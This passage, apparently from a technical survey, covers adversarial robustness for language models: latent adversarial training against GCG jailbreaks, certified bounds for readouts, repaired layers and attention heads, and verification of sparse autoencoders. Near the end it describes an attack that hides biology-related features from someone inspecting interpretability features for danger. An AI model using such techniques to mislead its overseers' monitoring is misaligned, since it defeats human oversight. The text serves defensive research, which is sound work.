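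They suggest that the model represents good character and the avoidance of harm in similar ways, so strengthening one strengthens the other. An experiment by Le and colleagues is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the model just learns to say no. Their data had 45 statements to agree with and 21 to disagree with. When they reversed the answers, the model practised disagreeing more often, yet it became less robust than the original to most attacks. Merzouk and colleagues, however, train by default only on statements to disagree with, so learning to say no could play a larger part in their results.

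### Making the search cheaper

LAT needs far less computation than a search over text, but most of that computation still goes to the perturbation search. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of the total. The paper studies language models used as classifiers, with an attacker who appends text to the input, and reduces the computation in two ways.

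First, they freeze the model and train only a small correction to the activations z at one layer:

z ← z + Rᵀ(Wz + b − Rz).

The matrix R picks out a few directions, and the correction replaces the component of z along them with the learned values Wz + b. The correction has to cover many tokens, because if it repairs only the last one, attention in later layers still carries over the perturbation from earlier tokens. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, extending the correction from the last token to the last 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

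Second, they search for the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model and then apply it to the full one. The copy omits the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores, where a neuron's score adds up

|activation × gradient of the loss with respect to that activation|

over a sample of training data. To first order, this product is the amount by which the loss changes if the neuron is switched off. The choice of neurons is crucial. GCG succeeded 33% of the time after training with this copy, but 95% of the time when He and colleagues removed the same number of neurons at random. Removing half the neurons by score also failed, with 89% success.

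The table shows the results of both changes together on film reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative. Without a defence, GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time.

| Model | GCG success, LAT (%) | GCG success, CAT (%) | GCG success, cheaper LAT (%) | Computation saved compared with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 8 | 15 | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10 | 35 | 26 | 41% |
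| Pythia-1.4B | 14 | 19 | 33 | 31% |

The saving averaged 29.6% but was smallest on the largest model, where savings matter most. Attacks succeeded two to seven times as often as after full LAT. The gap on Qwen was wider still against random appended text, at 38% compared with 6%. The clearest practical benefit is probably the 57% to 74% reduction in peak memory use.

LAT resisted GCG better than CAT did on all three models. But He and colleagues trained every weight with LAT and less than 1% as many parameters with CAT, so the comparison doesn't show whether perturbing hidden layers works better than perturbing embeddings.

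### Perturbations that no user can type

One objection to this training is that it prepares a model for attacks stronger than any a user can type. A prompt's embeddings come from a finite list, while a latent perturbation can move the activations in any direction. The training may therefore make the model less useful in order to protect it against activations that no prompt can produce.

Casper and colleagues reply that the extra strength is deliberate. Developers can search only a tiny part of all possible text, so they will miss some harmful prompts. A latent search may trigger the same internal process as a missed prompt without finding the prompt itself. A model that resists attacks throughout a region of activations also resists every prompt whose activations fall inside it, including ones nobody has thought of.

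This argument holds only if the region contains the activations that harmful prompts produce. The methods in the previous section compute such a region from the allowed inputs, while LAT uses a ball whose size the researchers choose by trial and error. A jailbreak can add hundreds of tokens to a request and may move the activations well outside that ball. Latent perturbations can therefore move activations in more directions than text can, but not necessarily farther. PGD may also miss harmful points inside the ball. Evidence for LAT therefore has to come from tests with real text, where it reduced the success of attacks that were not part of its training.

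The losses in usefulness partly support the objection, but the strength of the perturbations can't fully explain them. LPA also perturbs the embeddings and several hidden layers, yet Qwen3-8B refused far fewer harmless prompts when trained with LPA than with LAT. What the model is trained to do while its activations are perturbed also seems to matter a great deal.

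## What has been proved about hidden states in language models

The evidence for latent adversarial training comes from tests with attacks, not from proofs. Some proofs about hidden states in language models exist, but each covers only a small part of a model. How much a proof can cover depends mostly on the computation between the perturbed vector and the quantity to be bounded. The easiest case is when that computation is a single linear map.

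### A linear readout

*A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) examines a small recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state of 64 numbers after each. Each input is a command of one or two words, such as "RED NORTH", which means the point one unit north of a red landmark. After the last word, a linear readout W turns the hidden state into two coordinates.

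Adding a perturbation d to the hidden state moves the output by Wd, whatever the hidden state was. The readout's Lipschitz constant, known as the operator norm of W, is 1.680. A perturbation of length 0.5 can therefore move the output by at most

1.680 · 0.5 = 0.840.

This value is exact, because a perturbation along the most sensitive direction reaches it. The network carries out a command correctly if its output lies within 0.5 of the target. Every correct command therefore fails under some perturbation of the same size, because moving the output by 0.840 in one direction or its opposite always takes it more than 0.5 from the target.

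Quigley and Maynard also tried 256 random perturbations of length 0.5, which moved the output by only 0.095 on average. With two output coordinates, at least 62 of 64 perpendicular directions in the hidden space have no effect. A random vector spreads its length over all 64, so typically only about an eighth of it falls along the most sensitive direction. The commands would therefore look safe in tests with random noise, although a chosen perturbation of the same length defeats all of them. The typical share along any one direction is about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, so in a hidden state of 768 numbers it is about 1/28.

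The exact result covers only the readout. For perturbations of the word vectors, which also pass through the recurrent layer, Quigley and Maynard report a displacement of 0.240 at length 0.5. They computed this figure from a linear approximation, so it isn't a bound.

A language model that generates text also ends in a linear map that scores each possible next token. If w_a and w_b are the weights for tokens a and b, a perturbation of length ε just before this map can lower a's lead over b by at most ε‖w_a − w_b‖. Comparing this bound with the top token's lead over each other token shows whether the next token can change, provided the perturbation enters after the model's final normalisation.

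### A certified radius after repairing a layer

A perturbation one layer further back also passes through a nonlinear function, but a Lipschitz constant can still bound its effect. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bound for BERT and DistilBERT, two language models that classify text instead of writing it. Its method changes the weights of the last dense layer before the classification head so that the model correctly classifies a given list of adversarial sentences it previously got wrong.

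The method looks for the smallest weight change that gives every sentence on this list a margin of at least 1, while keeping a margin of at least 0.3 on a second list of sentences that the model already classifies correctly. The margin isn't linear in the weights, so each round uses a linear approximation and solves the resulting quadratic program with a standard solver. The next round recomputes the approximation at the new weights. Four to six rounds were enough to repair all the sentences.

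That every listed sentence is now correct needs no theorem, because running the repaired model confirms it. The certified radius goes further, since it covers infinitely many vectors around each sentence's representation v, the input to the repaired layer. If W is the repaired layer and W_c the classification head, the radius is

r = margin / 2L, where L = ‖W‖ · ‖W_c‖.

The activation function between the two layers is ReLU or tanh, neither of which increases distances, so it adds no factor to L. A perturbation of length r changes each class score by at most half the margin, which cannot reverse the decision. (The radius is somewhat smaller than necessary. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2·L times the length of the perturbation, so dividing the margin by √2·L would also be valid.)

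The bound covers the repaired layer, its activation function and the classification head, but not the transformer blocks that compute v from the text, so it gives no limit on how many words an attacker may change. Dividing r by a Lipschitz constant for those blocks, as in the transfer rule for image classifiers, would give a radius at the word vectors, but Hsu and colleagues don't compute such a constant.

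On a sentiment task, the median radius was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger weight changes that BERT needed. But much of the difference existed before the repair, since the norm of BERT's layer was already 13.4 then, compared with 2.2 for DistilBERT.

When they added random perturbations, labels first flipped at about 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. They conclude that the true robustness is much higher than the certificate shows. Random tests are weak evidence for this, as the linear readout illustrates. The representation has 768 numbers, so a random perturbation may have to be many times longer than the worst one to do the same damage. This could explain much of the factor of 25 for DistilBERT. It can't fully explain the larger factors for BERT, so the bound for BERT is probably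 loose.

The repair also improved accuracy on attacked sentences that weren't on the list. It rose from 22.3% to 69.0% for DistilBERT on the sentiment task, but only from 37.4% to 44.1% on a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Across both models and tasks, the repaired versions misclassified 7% to 16% of the ordinary texts that the models had classified correctly just before the repair.

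### Why attention is hard to bound

A proof that starts earlier in the model has to deal with attention. Learned linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. An attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each block, compares the current token's query q with the key k_j of every token it can see:

s_j = q · k_j / √m, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_l), output = Σ a_j v_j.

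Here m is the length of the query. The middle step, called softmax, turns the scores s_j into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values v_j.

If all the tokens' vectors can change, attention multiplies perturbed quantities twice, first a query by a key and then a weight by a value. The separate ranges of two factors can give a loose bound on their product. For example, if a single number x between −1 and 1 serves as both query and key, the score x² is never negative, but a verifier that uses only the two ranges has to allow for scores as low as −1.

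The same thing happens when weights multiply values. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, one with score x and value 1 − x, where x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and another with score and value fixed at 0. The highest output is 0.57, at x = −0.5, where the value is 1.5 and its weight is 0.38. Bounding the weight and the value separately gives an upper bound of 0.93, the product of the highest weight, 0.62, and the highest value, 1.5. No x produces both, because increasing x raises the weight and lowers the value.

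*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that attention is hard to verify because of the product of query and key, not because of softmax. If the values are fixed and each score has its own range, sorting the values is enough to find the exact worst case. When the query and key both vary in boxes, deciding whether the output can reach a given level is NP-hard, even with only two tokens. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always estimate the worst-case output to within 1/200 of the output's range once the score between the two tokens can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2. A change of that size multiplies the ratio of the two attention weights by about 3 to 7.

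If the current token doesn't change, its query is fixed and the problem becomes easy again. The output exceeds a level λ exactly when

Σ exp(s_j) · (v_j − λ) > 0,

where v_j is now the value along the direction of interest. Each term depends on only one token, so a program can maximise the terms separately and then adjust λ until the maximum of the sum is zero. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, this took a median of 0.13 seconds per head, and it also returns the perturbation that does the most damage.

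A similar method gives the exact worst case when each token's vector comes from an explicit list, even if the query varies. This applies to synonym substitutions at the first block, where a token's vector depends only on the word and its position. In later blocks, each vector also depends on the words before it, so the lists are no longer independent.

### Conic certificates for one attention head

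When the query varies, Ataei computes an upper bound on the head's output along one chosen direction. The method is conic programming, which optimises a linear function over certain convex sets. Each token's normalised vector may move anywhere within a ball of radius ρ, independently of the others.

The relaxation uses a separate variable for each product of two quantities, which can be perturbation coordinates or attention weights. It requires the matrix of these variables to be positive semidefinite, as a matrix of actual products of real numbers always is. This constraint keeps part of the relation between the factors. In the example with x as both query and key, it forces the variable for x² to be at least the square of x, which excludes negative scores.

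For softmax, the relaxation keeps the lower limit exp(t) exact and replaces the upper limit with a straight line between the curve's values at the ends of the range of t. The line's error shrinks with the square of the range's width. The guaranteed limit on the whole bound's error shrinks the same way, so halving a small radius ρ cuts that limit to about a quarter but only halves the range of the output. On a test problem with two keys and radii from 0.0125 to 0.2, the bound exceeded the true worst case by less than 0.0005. The guarantee stops being useful when the scores can change by about 1 and attention is spread over several tokens.

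Earlier verifiers for transformers pass linear bounds or zonotopes through the product and the softmax separately. They can be fast, but none comes with a limit on how loose its result may be. Ataei shows that treating one operation at a time gives looser bounds because each operation's curved part contributes its own worst case, even if no single input produces all of them together. On GPT-2 small, the conic bound was tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

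The bound takes much longer to compute than the exact solution for a fixed query. The table gives the median time for one head on four processor threads.

| Tokens the head can see | Side of the matrix of products | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 970 | 22 |
| 9 | about 1,740 | 115 |
| 13 | about 2,510 | 382 |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so bounding each one once at the thirteenth token would take about 15 hours, and ordinary prompts are far longer than thirteen tokens. The solver's answer also needs a correction before it counts as a proof. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run on artificial heads, the answer was lower than a value the relaxation could reach. Ataei therefore computes a slightly higher bound that remains valid even when the solver's solution is inexact.

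Each certificate covers one head at one position in the text. The head's output is added to the residual stream, so if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, the certificate can also bound the head's direct effect on the difference between two next-token logits. It doesn't cover how later layers process the changed output.

### Bounding the error of a replacement layer

Each transformer block also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. A single neuron in the MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train replacements that are easier to interpret because only a few of their units, called features, are active at a time. A transcoder imitates the MLP, and a sparse autoencoder reproduces the residual stream. Researchers then interpret the features, assuming that the replacement computes nearly the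 same thing as the original.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to test that assumption over a region of hidden states. For each test sentence, they replace words with synonyms, record the hidden state at one chosen word in each version, and draw a box around these hidden states. The verifier then treats the original minus the replacement as a single network and tries to prove that no entry of its output exceeds δ in absolute value anywhere in the box.

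The search for the smallest provable δ usually starts at 100. The program halves δ if the proof succeeds and doubles it if the verifier finds a counterexample or exceeds its 10-second limit. Once one value has succeeded and another has failed, the program tries their geometric mean, for example 35.4 after success at 50 and failure at 25. It makes at most 12 attempts and keeps the smallest proved value. A time-out can make the result looser, but the result is still sound. PGD searches the same box for a lower bound on the true worst case.

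The replacement for GPT-2's residual stream has 24,576 features but only 768 inputs. Ladner and Althoff keep the computation manageable by exploiting the replacement's single nonlinear layer. They bound each feature's input, choose a linear relaxation for the feature, and multiply the matrices on either side of the layer into one small matrix. The computation took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and block on a laptop.

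At layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved limit on the sparse autoencoder's error was typically below 1, about as much as rewording changed the residual stream. The limits were larger at later layers, and generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. The errors that PGD found also increased with depth, so the verifier's approximations can't explain the whole trend. The method also worked on an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B. At layer 1, after one word was replaced, PGD found a median error of 0.055 and the verifier proved a median limit of 0.225.

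Training the replacement on the verifier's bounds lowered the proved error at GPT-2's layer 6 by about 90%. The median was still about 50, though, in boxes whose widest coordinate typically allowed a change of only 0.69 in either direction. A further test used boxes that allow the same change in every coordinate:

| Allowed change per coordinate | Median proved error, original autoencoder | Median proved error, trained on bounds |
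|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining made the bound worse for the smallest box and better for the others. The values in the last row are very rough because the search starts at 100 and took nine doublings to reach 51,200, which left few attempts to narrow the result down.

A small error doesn't guarantee a stable interpretation either. The verifier could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box, even after retraining. Some change in the top features may be correct, because GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the rewordings that replaced a single word.

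Ladner and Althoff also show how an attack could mislead someone who checks the features for signs of danger. In a request about culturing a sample, the attack removed all four biology-related features from the eight strongest. PGD found this hidden state by searching the region spanned by the reworded sentences, so it may be a vector that no sentence produces, although they present it as the effect of a synonym. The boxes used in the proofs may also contain such vectors, and they may miss the hidden states of rewordings that nobody tried.

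Each proof compares the outputs of one layer and its replacement at one position in the text, but doesn't bound how the difference between them affects the rest of the model.

### From one layer to a generated text

Ladner and Althoff propose connecting the layer proofs by assume-guarantee reasoning, in which a verifier proves that each block maps its box of hidden states into the next block's box. They haven't completed such a proof, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 their boxes are about five times too small. Enlarging the boxes would weaken the other bounds. In the table, increasing their size from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the proved error more than a hundredfold, with or without retraining.

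Even a proof from the first block to the last would cover only one next token. A language model adds that token to its input and runs again, so one changed token can change every token after it. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, a proof could proceed step by step, because once no allowed perturbation can change the first token, the second step starts from the same text. A text of 200 tokens would need 200 such proofs, and the smallest certified radius among them would limit the whole text. Many language models instead choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so there is no single output text for a proof to preserve.

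Safety also does not require the model to preserve the exact text, because many different answers to a request are harmless. A proof that the model never gives a harmful answer would need a formal definition of harm that a verifier can process. A trained classifier could supply one, but its mistakes would then carry over into the proof, as the mistakes of the detector for right-hand bends did in the driving proof.
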